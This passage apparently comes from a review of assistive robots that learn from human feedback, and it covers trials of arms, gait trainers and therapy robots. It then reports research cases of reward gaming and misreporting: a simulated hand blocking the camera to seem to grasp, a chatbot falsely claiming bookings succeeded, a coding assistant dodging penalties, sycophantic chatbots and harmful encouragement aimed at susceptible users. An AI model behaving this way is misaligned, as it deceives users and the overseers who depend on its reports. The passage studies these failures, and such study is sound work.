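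A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. A user with a tremor could watch recorded deliveries and rate each one good or bad, both by pressing a button and by telling a researcher. A week later she could judge the same recordings again. If her presses often disagreed with what she said, the controls would be the cause. If her spoken judgements changed from one week to the next, the controls couldn't be the cause, and the researchers could ask her what had changed.

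## Trials of assistive robots that learned from users, carers or therapists

Most people in the experiments described so far taught a simulated learner or rated a robot that was following a script. A working assistive robot has to learn despite an arm that can't always move as commanded, a camera that misreads faces, and a user who may lose interest. Five trials published between 2019 and 2024 tested such robots, but none relied on approval from a patient or a disabled user. Researchers either gave feedback themselves by pressing keys or took the learning signal from therapists, game scores or a camera.

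### Teaching an arm to reach and a machine to walk a patient

In *Advancing the Acceptance and Use of Wheelchair-mounted Robotic Manipulators*, Petrich (2022) adapted TAMER to train a Kinova Gen3, a light robot arm with seven joints, to reach for a bottle of painkillers. Every 1.5 seconds, the software moved the gripper forwards, backwards, left, right, up or down. The teacher pressed one key when the gripper moved towards the bottle and another when it moved away.

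The software also used these presses to guess which object the teacher wanted. It had the location of every object in advance, and gave each one a confidence score,

c = 1 − (d + 10rΔd)/D,

or 0 if the result was negative. Here d is the gripper's distance from the object in metres, Δd is the change in that distance during the latest step, r is the teacher's reward, and D is the arm's reach, which Petrich set at 1 metre. Once an object scored 0.85, the arm moved into position to grasp it without further feedback.

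A single press can determine whether the arm tries to grasp an object under this formula. Suppose the gripper has just moved 2 cm closer to an object and is now 30 cm away. With no press, the object's score is 0.70. Approval raises it to 0.90, so the arm moves to grasp the object, while disapproval lowers it to 0.50. If a user presses the wrong key as the gripper approaches the wrong object, the arm may grasp it. Even correct approval raises the score of every object the gripper happens to be approaching. Petrich found no change in performance when there were more objects to choose from, but the teachers in those tests knew how the system worked.

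Petrich compared TAMER with three kinds of manual control. Six people aged 11 to 61 moved the arm with a device that imitated a one-axis sip-and-puff control, a two-axis joystick and a three-axis joystick. They practised for ten minutes with each and then made three reaches. They had to change modes more often when the control had fewer axes, because each mode covers only some of the arm's movements.

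| Control | Mean time in seconds | Mean mode changes | Mean number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 72.1 | 22.6 | 22,320 |
| Two axes | 60.9 | 10.2 | 18,633 |
| Three axes | 36.6 | 2.8 | 7,993 |
| TAMER | 96.7 | 0 | 96.7 |

TAMER was the slowest, but it seems to have needed far fewer inputs. Petrich concludes that it placed less physical and mental load on the user. Two problems weaken the figures as evidence for this. The one-axis control recorded about 310 inputs per second, so the software was evidently counting device readings rather than deliberate hand movements. The thesis also gives the same mean (96.7) and standard deviation (32.1) for TAMER's time and number of inputs, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

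The six participants never used TAMER because COVID restrictions stopped them from returning. The researchers ran the TAMER trials themselves, in Petrich's home. According to the thesis, the experiments would have to be repeated in a controlled setting before publication, and new ones should include people who might need such an arm. The trials therefore show that TAMER can guide a seven-jointed arm to an object, but not that a disabled user could teach the arm to do this.

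According to Petrich, the main cause of failure was that the software credited rewards to the wrong movements, as had happened with Nexi. These errors had a worse effect on this arm because it had more actions to choose from, and the model took longer to recover. Making each movement last at least 1.5 seconds reduced the problem.

A second fault came from the arm's geometry. In some positions, called singular configurations, the joints line up so that the gripper can't move in certain directions. When this happened under manual control, people moved the arm the other way without thinking, but TAMER kept choosing the impossible movement. The teacher pressed the negative key to make it try something else, and the software recorded the movement as bad, although it would have been fine with the joints at different angles. The feedback was reasonable, but the software's description of the state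 left out the joint angles that explained it. Petrich added them to the model's inputs and made the arm try a different movement at random if it received several negative signals in one step.

Near the limit of its reach, the arm sometimes alternated between two movements, whatever the teacher pressed. TAMER doesn't add up future reward, so this can't have been a positive reward cycle, though it looks like one. Petrich describes it as a local minimum, meaning that further feedback no longer changed the model's predictions. To deal with it, she made some of the arm's movements random, and more of them as negative feedback accumulated. That may be acceptable when an arm is reaching for a bottle, but an arm holding a cup near someone's face would become least predictable just when that person was objecting to its movements.

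In *Using Human Ratings for Feedback Control*, Menner, Neuner and colleagues (2020) avoided trial and error on the patient. They worked with the Lokomat, a treadmill with a motorised frame that moves a patient's legs while a harness carries part of their weight. Therapists judge by eye how to adjust its 13 settings, such as walking speed and the range of movement at each hip. The researchers note that reinforcement learning would typically need a few hundred human ratings to find good settings, which is not feasible with a patient.

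They collected the ratings beforehand. Sixteen nondisabled people let the machine walk them at good and bad settings, staying passive to imitate patients with little or no ability to walk. The researchers then used therapists' ratings to train a model that predicts how good a gait is from the angle, torque and power at the hip and knee joints. Its formula is

r(x) = ½xᵀWx + wᵀx + b,

where x is the list of measurements, and W, w and b are numbers fitted to the ratings. The researchers required W to be negative definite, which gives the function a single peak, like a hill. With only one measurement, for example, the model might be r(x) = 4 − 2(x − 1)². Its slope is +4 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 2, so from either side the way to a better rating is towards x = 1. A second model works out which settings to change to move the gait in that direction.

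 Menner and colleagues tested the system live on ten nondisabled people. Starting from several poor gaits, it improved their walking within a few adjustments.

The fitting method tolerates some mistaken ratings, so a therapist's occasional error should do little harm. A bias shared by all the therapists would be more serious. If they all preferred steps that were slightly too short, the peak would be in the wrong place, and the machine would guide every patient towards short steps because one model serves everybody. Patients with stiff or spastic legs may also produce torques that were not in the model's training data. One of the four researchers worked for the Lokomat's manufacturer.

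### Scores and demonstrations in place of approval

Robots that help through conversation and games can often measure how well the user is doing, so their designers may not need to use anyone's approval as feedback. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes Kiwi, a tabletop "space explorer" robot that asked children to help it get home by playing maths games on a tablet. Seventeen autistic children aged three to seven had Kiwi at home for an average of 41 days. It ran without an operator, and families could switch it on and off as they liked.

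Kiwi learned how hard to make each of ten games and how explicit its hints should be. For difficulty, the reward was the game's level, from 1 to 5, if the child made five or fewer mistakes, and minus the level if the child made more. The software picked the next game at random, so its choice of level didn't affect which game came later, and it had no loop of actions to exploit.

The formula also determines how often a child can fail before the robot chooses an easier level, perhaps without the designer noticing. If a child exceeds the mistake limit with probability p at level 5, the average reward there is 5(1 − 2p). If the same child never exceeds it at level 3, the reward there is always 3. Level 5 then has the higher average as long as p is below 0.2, so the robot would choose it even if the child failed almost one game in five. A confident child might enjoy that, but another child might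 give up.

The robot took more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, to begin to settle on a level. It had 50 combinations of game and level to learn about, so 100 games gave it an average of only two tries at each. If a child was distracted during one of those tries, the reward could change from +5 to −5 and make a suitable level look like the worst. The seven children with usable video were engaged only about 65% of the time. Kiwi's hints settled sooner, after 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help.

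Children who needed easier games were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suggest this was because these children had to play many games that were too hard before the robot adapted. If so, the burden of the robot's learning fell mainly on the children who were struggling most.

All 16 children who completed the maths tests improved, by an average of about seven points on each of two scales. The researchers credit the robot's personalisation, but the trial had no control group, and every child was also receiving full-time education and therapy. The paper contradicts itself about whether the robot adapted to one child, P16, who gained 15 and 12 points. One passage reports 129 games and a failure to adapt, while another reports 592 games and eventual success. If the first passage is correct, P16's gains would suggest that adaptation wasn't necessary.

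In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that learned from a therapist's demonstrations how much help to give people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The patients had to put numbered tokens in order on a board, and the robot could choose among seven levels of help, starting with none. The researchers had considered having a therapist guide the robot's learning with rewards, but decided against it because they thought this would burden the therapist and the rewards might become inconsistent as the therapist changed strategy.

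The therapist first filled in a questionnaire about each patient's abilities and helped the patient through six rounds of the exercise. The software used this information to build a simulated patient and a simulated therapist, which generated many more demonstrations. It then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. It adjusted this function until the resulting policy matched the demonstrations on average in features such as the amount of help given and the number of attempts. After each round with the robot, the software compared the patient's score with the same patient's average under the human therapist. The robot gave less help in the next round if the patient was doing better than expected, and more if the patient was doing worse.

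Twenty-two patients completed six rounds with the therapist and, a week later, six with the robot. The therapist rated the robot's choices from 1 to 5, and his average rating rose from 3.51 after the first round to 4.77 after the last. The software didn't learn from these ratings, but they aren't an independent check, because the same man had given the demonstrations and described the patients. They mainly measure how closely the robot's choices came to match his own judgement. He also knew which round he was rating and may have expected the robot to improve, although the researchers had not told him their hypotheses.

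Patients needed an average of 9.42 attempts with the robot and 11.55 with the therapist, and their scores varied less from round to round with the robot. But everyone worked with the therapist first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Andriella and colleagues think this is unlikely because the patients already knew exercises of this kind and had memory impairments. They suggest that the therapist may have grown tired or bored, since patients he saw in the morning did better than those he saw later. Patients found the exercise more mentally demanding with the robot (6.27 out of 10) than with the therapist (5.15).

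Both robots could run out of useful actions. One of the oldest children in Kiwi's trial found even the hardest level too easy. Andriella and colleagues warn that a patient might still do much better than expected after their robot had stopped helping altogether, and the robot couldn't make the exercise harder. An accurate signal can't correct a robot in either case, because the right response isn't one of its available actions.

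### Rewards read from faces and brains

A camera can supply reward without the user having to give feedback, but the software then has to interpret the images. In *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* (Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2024), a small humanoid called QTrobot read out three, five or seven emotion words, and the player had to repeat the sequence on a tablet. The robot learned which sequence length to choose and when to encourage or challenge the player. Its reward came partly from the player's answers and partly from how engaged they looked on camera.

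The researchers trained the engagement software on people who were acting engaged or disengaged. It used 32 measurements of head position, facial movement and gaze, and classified about 85% of the acted examples correctly. Natural behaviour was harder to classify. Some players closed their eyes to concentrate on the words, which affected the results, and the software often classified people as disengaged if they sat too far away, even when they were looking straight at the robot.

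These errors went directly into the reward. In the version researchers tested with people, a correct answer earned 2, 4 or 6, depending on the length of the sequence, and a wrong answer earned −1. The software then multiplied the engagement score, which ranged from −1 to +1, by a weight of 3 or 5 and added the result to the reward. The table shows the results for a weight of 3, assuming the software classifies closed eyes as complete disengagement.

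| What the player does | Reward for the answer | Reward for engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats three words correctly, watching the robot | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Gets five words wrong, watching the robot | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Repeats five words correctly, eyes closed | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The robot receives less reward when a player closes her eyes to concentrate and gets the harder sequence right than when a player watches the robot and gets the same sequence wrong. If a player closes her eyes only for long sequences, the robot will learn to give her short ones.

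The software's readings also did not match what people said. Twenty students and university staff played the game to provide training data. In a survey afterwards, about half said the shortest sequences had engaged them, and the rest said they had felt neutral. But the researchers used the software's readings to sort nine of the 20 into a group they describe as mostly disengaged. That group did about as well in the game as the others.

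Six adults, none of them patients, then tried the robot in three conditions: it chose actions at random, it followed a policy trained in simulation, or a supervisor could replace an unsuitable action before the robot carried it out. After three supervised sessions, all six scored higher in a fourth, unsupervised session than in their first, though two improved only slightly. They may simply have got better at the game, since they played four sessions in the supervisor condition and only one in each of the others. The number of corrections the supervisor made did not fall significantly as training went on.

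Mistakes by the supervisor could slow learning further. When Stolarz and colleagues simulated supervisors who chose a random action 10% or 20% of the time, training took longer, and in the long run the number of corrections sometimes rose or stayed the same instead of falling to zero.

Facial expressions may be even less reliable with older users. Andriella and colleagues left them out of their robot's inputs because their patients' faces had shown no particular emotion during the earlier sessions. The patients expressed their feelings more through movement and speech. The researchers also note that most emotion-recognition software works poorly on older adults, partly because training data contains too few of them and partly because faces change with age.

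Brain recordings could help when a face is hard to read. When people notice an error, scalp electrodes can often detect an electrical response called an error-related potential, which software could turn into a reward of −1. But the response can also follow a person's own mistake, so the software would have to work out whose error the person had noticed. Other brain measures are even less direct signs of whether someone approves of what a robot is doing. *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* (Yuan, Klavon and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that used scalp electrodes to measure how attentive children with cerebral palsy were during therapy, but a child might pay close attention to a robot because she dislikes what it is doing. A headset could also distract children with autism, which is partly why Stolarz and colleagues chose a camera.

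A decoder's errors combine with the person's own just as wrong button presses do. Suppose a user judges the robot's actions correctly 90% of the time and the decoder reads her reaction correctly 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the label that reaches the learning algorithm is correct with probability

C = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

At 74%, the label is less reliable than either the person or the decoder.

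The software can make up for some of the decoder's errors by taking a majority vote over repeated reactions to the same action. Five decoded reactions give the right answer about 89% of the time and seven about 92%, so the user has to react seven times to do better than a single judgment read perfectly. These figures assume that errors are independent. If the decoder fails because the user sits too far from the camera, it will fail in the same way every time, and a vote won't correct it.

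Each further stage of interpretation lowers reliability again. For a chain of yes-or-no judgments that are correct with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the reliability of the final label is

C = ½[1 + (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)(2p₃ − 1)…].

If the example above had a third stage that was right 80% of the time, C would fall from 0.74 to about 0.64. Munster and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *Personalized Human–Robot Cognitive Interaction via a Novel Fuzzy Logic Control*, propose a social robot with two such stages. It estimates a person's state of mind from their emotional responses, then turns that estimate into a reward for its latest action. Both stages use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "she is happy" can be partly true, so the yes-or-no formula is only a rough guide to how their errors would combine. They tested the method on simulated participants based on two online surveys and left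 experiments with people for later, so its accuracy with real emotional responses is unknown.

### Why trials like these would rarely reveal harm

The trials can show that a robot learned something, but they are poorly suited to measuring how often robots hurt people because they learned the wrong thing. Most trials were small or short, and the people who tested the robots often weren't the intended users.

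| Robot | Source of the learning signal | Who tested it | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinova arm | Approval and disapproval | The researchers | Reaches of about 97 seconds |
| Lokomat | Therapists' ratings, collected beforehand | Ten nondisabled people | A few adjustments |
| Kiwi | Mistakes and requests for help | 17 autistic children | 41 days on average |
| CARESSER's robot | A therapist's demonstrations and patients' scores | 22 patients | Six rounds in little more than an hour |
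| QTrobot | Answers, apparent engagement and a supervisor's corrections | Six adults | Six game sessions |

If misled learning injured one user in 100 during a trial, a trial with 22 people would have only a 20% chance of at least one injury (1 − 0.99²²), and a trial with six people would have a 6% chance. Even if all 22 people finished a trial unharmed, the true injury rate could be as high as about 13%, at the 95% confidence level.

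Supervision makes harm rarer still. In CARESSER's trial, the therapist sat behind the patient, ready to help, and an experimenter sat two metres away. The robot also stopped moving whenever the patient picked up a token, and it could ask a carer to step in when the patient did something unexpected. These precautions are sensible with vulnerable people, but they make it hard to tell what the robot would do without them. Suppose it attempted something harmful in one round in 100, and the people in the room prevented nine out of ten of these attempts. Over the trial's 132 rounds with the robot, the chance that any patient would be harmed would be about 12%. The number of times someone had to intervene would be a much better measure of the robot's behaviour than the number of injuries.

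Kiwi's trial was the closest to ordinary use, since the robot spent weeks in family homes without an operator. But because of technical problems, the researchers had enough usable video and audio to analyse engagement for only seven of the 17 children. If the robot had upset one of the others, the researchers could have learned about it only from the game records or from their fortnightly interviews with the family.

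Short trials also miss changes in what people want. Petrich cites surveys in which people expected to use a robot arm mainly for preparing food and drink, picking things up and hobbies. Once they owned one, their priorities shifted towards work and personal hygiene. She notes that in most research on assistive arms, a few people each try a system for about an hour in a laboratory, and she argues for longer tests in users' homes.

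The results of small trials can't easily be combined, because researchers measure different things. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 99 articles on robots for cognitive training, 53 of which included experiments with people who had cognitive disabilities. They name small samples, non-standard measures and uncontrollable factors among the field's main limitations. If ten small trials all recorded unsafe actions in the same way, their combined results could reveal a pattern that none of them could show alone.

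An injury may be hard to trace to a robot's learning. If an arm spills hot tea on its user, the gripper may have slipped, the camera may have measured the distance wrongly, or the software may have credited last week's approval to the wrong movement. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the arm's record of every feedback signal, when it arrived, which action it was credited to and how the model's predictions changed. An incident report that described only the spill would leave the cause unknown, so a lack of reports attributing injuries to faulty learning would be weak evidence that learning from feedback is safe.

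Social robots can harm people without injuring them, so the harm may never appear in an incident report. A child who gets three weeks of games that are too hard may decide that she is bad at maths, and a patient whose robot helps too much may miss practice he needed. Without a comparison group, it would be difficult to tell that the robot was responsible.

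## Evidence that feedback can be gamed

A patient may be delighted with a therapy robot that helps her too much, and if the robot learns from her approval, it will keep helping too much. Approval can rise in three main ways without the task going any better. The robot may look more successful than it is. It may change the person's mood, expectations or preferences so that she approves more readily. Or someone may reward it for something other than the task, as when a patient praises a robot coach for letting her skip her exercises or a carer rewards a robot for keeping the room quiet. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and chatbots rather than care robots.

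### A coach that learns to choose the easy set

Suppose a robot coach can offer its user an easy set of exercises or a hard one. These numbers are invented:

| | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hard set | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A robot that learns from approval alone chooses the easy set, however many ratings it collects. The designer could add a measure of benefit, such as recovered strength, and give it a weight w:

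score = (1 − w) × approval + w × benefit.

The easy set then scores 0.9 − 0.7w and the hard set 0.6 + 0.2w, where w is the weight on benefit. The scores are equal at w = 1/3, so the robot switches to the hard set only when benefit has more than a third of the weight. At w = 0.3, the easy set still scores higher, 0.69 to 0.66.

The threshold is the difference in approval divided by the sum of the two differences, which is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. If the robot's sensors detected only half the difference in benefit, the threshold would rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or one half. This matters because benefit is usually harder to measure than approval. For example, a user may smile immediately but take weeks to regain strength.

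The user may give the easy set a 0.9 because she believes it is doing her good, because it puts her in a better mood, or because she knows it is useless and wants a rest. The software receives the same number in each case, but the designer would need a different remedy for each.

### Looking successful

The best-known case of a robot that only looked successful comes from the work of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained software on people's comparisons of short clips of its behaviour, using feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the developers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The raters saw the scene from a single camera, and the software learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding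 it. The developers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

This old anecdote doesn't show how often such things happen, but it is easy to see why it happened. Suppose that early in training a real grasp succeeds one time in five, while blocking the camera convinces the raters nine times in ten. If each approval gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.9 for blocking and 0.2 for grasping. As the software shifts towards blocking, it gets less practice at grasping.

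Chatbots can hide failures in a similar way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to book travel for simulated users. Its booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot admitted it. After training on this feedback, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

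Software can also score better by keeping its failures out of its training data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding assistant that their company retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. Training originally discarded any example in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so the assistant learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The company says it corrected both faults. A robot arm that delivers drinks could develop a similar habit if its training left out every delivery that ended in an emergency stop, because stopping would let it avoid disapproval.

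A robot can earn a high score without fooling anybody when software learns to predict people's approval and then trains the robot to maximise the predicted approval. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated arms that fed a person or scratched an itch. A program compared pairs of attempts using a known reward function, and the researchers trained a model on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one arm on the model's predictions and another on that reward function itself.

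| Task | Comparisons the model predicted correctly | Success when trained on the model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The model gave the worse feeding arm an average score of 277 and the better one 124. In most of the attempts it had learned from, the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so moving it towards the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. If it deducted a point for every centimetre the spoon was in front of the mouth, for example, a spoon 20 cm in front would score −20, one at the mouth would score 0, and one 10 cm behind the mouth would score +10. The trained arm moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

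These are assistive tasks, but no person gave feedback or received help. A user teaching the arm live would presumably object when the spoon went past her ear, and TAMER would lower its prediction. The danger is greater when a designer collects all the ratings beforehand, because nobody is there to correct the model when the robot does something new.

### Changing the person who approves

A robot can also earn more approval by changing what its user approves of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up content with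 an unhealthy diet.

To analyse such cases, they add a second variable to the usual description of reinforcement learning. Besides the state s, there is the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her judgement, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a can change both s and θ. The reward is written R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, because the same event can earn different rewards depending on her cognitive state. If she judges each action as it happens, a system that adds up her rewards maximises

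R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The system can raise this sum by choosing actions that suit her current θ, or by changing her θ to one that is easier to satisfy.

In another example with invented numbers, a patient is determined to recover and rates hard sets at 0.6 and easy sets at only 0.3. The coach could spend one session telling her she already does enough. This would annoy her, and she would rate the session 0.1, but she would then believe the coach and rate easy sets at 0.9.

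| Sessions | Total approval from hard sets | Total approval from persuading her, then easy sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

Persuading her lowers the reward by 0.5 in the first session and raises it by 0.3 in each later one, so the total gain is positive from the third session onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of problems, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always earn the most reward by causing the change.

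Carroll and colleagues show that a myopic robot, which doesn't plan for later sessions, is only partly safe. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less worthwhile, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. In their example, a recommender system that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, which gets more engagement today but gradually destroys the user's trust. A system that looks further ahead avoids it.

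They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count when a person's preferences change, and find faults in all of them. Here is how six might apply to the coach.

| What the coach tries to satisfy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The patient's judgement at each session, added up | The coach gains by lowering her standards |
| Her judgement on the first day | It ignores good reasons to change her mind |
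| Her judgement at the end of treatment | It ignores her objections along the way |
| Her judgement in the present session only | It may still choose the easy set |
| The judgement she would have reached without a coach | It gives up on helping her to value exercise more |
| Every judgement she might come to hold, each of which must rate the coach at least as good as no coach | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

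Carroll and colleagues place TAMER in the first row, but because it is myopic, it seems closer to the fourth.

Some influence on users' preferences is welcome. A coach that helps a patient enjoy exercise has changed her preferences, and her therapist may have chosen it for exactly that reason. According to Carroll and colleagues, the mathematics alone may not be enough to distinguish good influence from bad, because the same numbers can seem good or bad to us depending on the situation they describe. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable.

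### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Carroll and colleagues' argument is about the behaviour that would maximise reward, which a real learning algorithm may never find. Experiments with language models show that ordinary training can find some of it. In another of their tests, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on conversations with simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The chatbot had already had safety training, and its answers were almost entirely unproblematic at first. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations, had the simulated users mark them as good or bad, and retrained the chatbot on the marks. When every user approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds.

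In a later experiment, only 2% of users still rewarded harmful encouragement, and descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

So few people can have this effect if the chatbot can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose harmful advice gets a reward of +1 from the susceptible 2% and −1 from everyone else. If the chatbot gave it to everybody, the average reward would be 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would eliminate it. But a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can give harmful advice only to the susceptible 2%, getting the +1 rewards without the −1s.

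Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They argue that their findings still matter if a small minority of real people give similar feedback.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy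 in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks also relied partly on user approval. In a trial before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed because several things changed at once.

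A live experiment at Meta isolates the effect of approval better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as one of three rewards. The other two rewarded helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers varied only the weight on hearts and randomly assigned users to the resulting chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

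| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A separate reward model, rather than the users, produced the helpfulness scores. The chatbots learned to say goodbye because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing, even though hearts carried less than a quarter of the total weight. If a feeding robot's user usually smiled at the end of a meal, the robot could make the same mistake and learn to end meals early.

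Hearts were also biased against refusals, even appropriate ones. This could be a problem for any assistive robot that sometimes has to refuse, such as when a user who can't swallow safely asks it for a drink.

More recent evidence suggests that people often don't notice when a reply they like is bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. They used software to flag conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users let the chatbot make value judgements or personal decisions for them. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret, so approval seems to fall once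 people recognise the harm.

The study is observational, and people chose which conversations to rate. It also doesn't show that training always amplifies the bias. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic-style training would use to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and selecting the replies it scored highest had little effect on how many were of the flagged kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly describes earlier research on flattery as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

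### Rewarding the robot for something else

People can also mislead a robot that has done nothing to influence them. Suppose a robot prompts an elderly man to get up and walk every hour, and he complains loudly after half of the prompts. His carer, in the next room, presses −1 when she hears a complaint and +1 when all is quiet. Prompting therefore scores 0 on average, while staying silent scores 1. Her feedback is consistent and she may mean well, but it teaches the robot to stop prompting him.

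Some users might mislead a robot on purpose. Kiwi gained or lost reward equal to a maths game's level, depending on how many mistakes the child made. A child who wanted easy games could deliberately fail half of those above level 1, so that the harder games earned Kiwi 0 on average while level 1 games earned it 1. A patient using CARESSER's robot could get more help by doing worse than usual. In both cases, the record would look much like that of someone who was really struggling.

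There is little direct evidence of this from care robots. The trials of working robots described earlier were not designed to measure whether people tested or tricked the robots. Williams and colleagues list deliberate attempts to steer a chatbot towards harmful behaviour among the reasons for bad feedback, and Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but both were writing about chatbots. Someone who depends on a robot for her meals has more reason than a chatbot user to want it to work, and probably more time to discover what it responds to.

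It can also be unfair to call this gaming. A patient who praises a robot coach for skipping her exercises may be telling it what she wants. If she chose the programme herself, she is entitled to change her mind, and the robot has understood her correctly. Her praise is misleading only if the robot is meant to carry out a plan that she still endorses or that someone else has the authority to set.

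### A robot with one user and a few actions

A chatbot can produce almost any sentence, including lies and flattery its developers never imagined, while a robot coach with only two exercise sets and five recorded phrases can't invent an excuse. The robot also has much less training data. Williams and colleagues created 76,800 different openings for the conversations about harmful desires, whereas a home robot might receive a few ratings a day.

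Physical help is also often easier to check than a chatbot's claims. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when users are real than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. A user knows whether she has had a drink, but she may not know whether this month's exercises have strengthened her hip. This protection is therefore weakest in rehabilitation, where the benefit arrives late.

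Having only one user removes another protection. The chatbot had to learn to recognise the 2% of users it targeted, but a robot that learns from one susceptible person doesn't have to distinguish her from anyone else. No other users' disapproval can outweigh her approval, and the designer has no comparison group that might show the robot behaving differently with her than with others. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they studied to be worse in models trained for individual users.

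A single user can also change a small learner quickly. Suppose the coach predicts a reward of 0.6 for hard sets and 0.2 for easy ones, and its step size is 0.1. If she gives −1 after each hard set, the prediction for hard sets falls to 0.44, then 0.30, then 0.17. It is now below the prediction for easy sets, so the coach switches to those after three presses. Three false reactions would have little effect among the million examples in Han and colleagues' training data.

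Even a machine as simple as the coach could learn to mislead its user, because reward can select misleading behavior without any intention to mislead. The coach has no model of its user's mind and can't plan a deception, so it can't manipulate anyone if manipulation requires intention. But the drink arm had no intention either when it learned to keep wobbling the cup after its user laughed. The clickbait example requires a system to look only one step ahead, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to mislead users in conversations of one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't make them significantly more harmful.

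The objection identifies a real limit, since a robot can learn only from actions it can try. If both exercise sets are equally good for the patient, choosing the one she prefers does no harm, whatever learning algorithm the robot uses. The risk depends on whether any available action pleases her without helping her. It grows when a designer lets a language model write the coach's speech, because the coach can then try telling her she has done enough for today.

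## Algorithms that detect unreliable feedback, and how they were tested

Several algorithms try to identify a teacher's incorrect signals during learning so that the robot can ignore them and learn from the rest. The simplest treats every signal as equally reliable, while others treat a teacher as more reliable in some situations than in others. Most check the feedback against another source, such as a sensor that detects whether the task succeeded, which limits where they can be used.

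### How far to trust a button press

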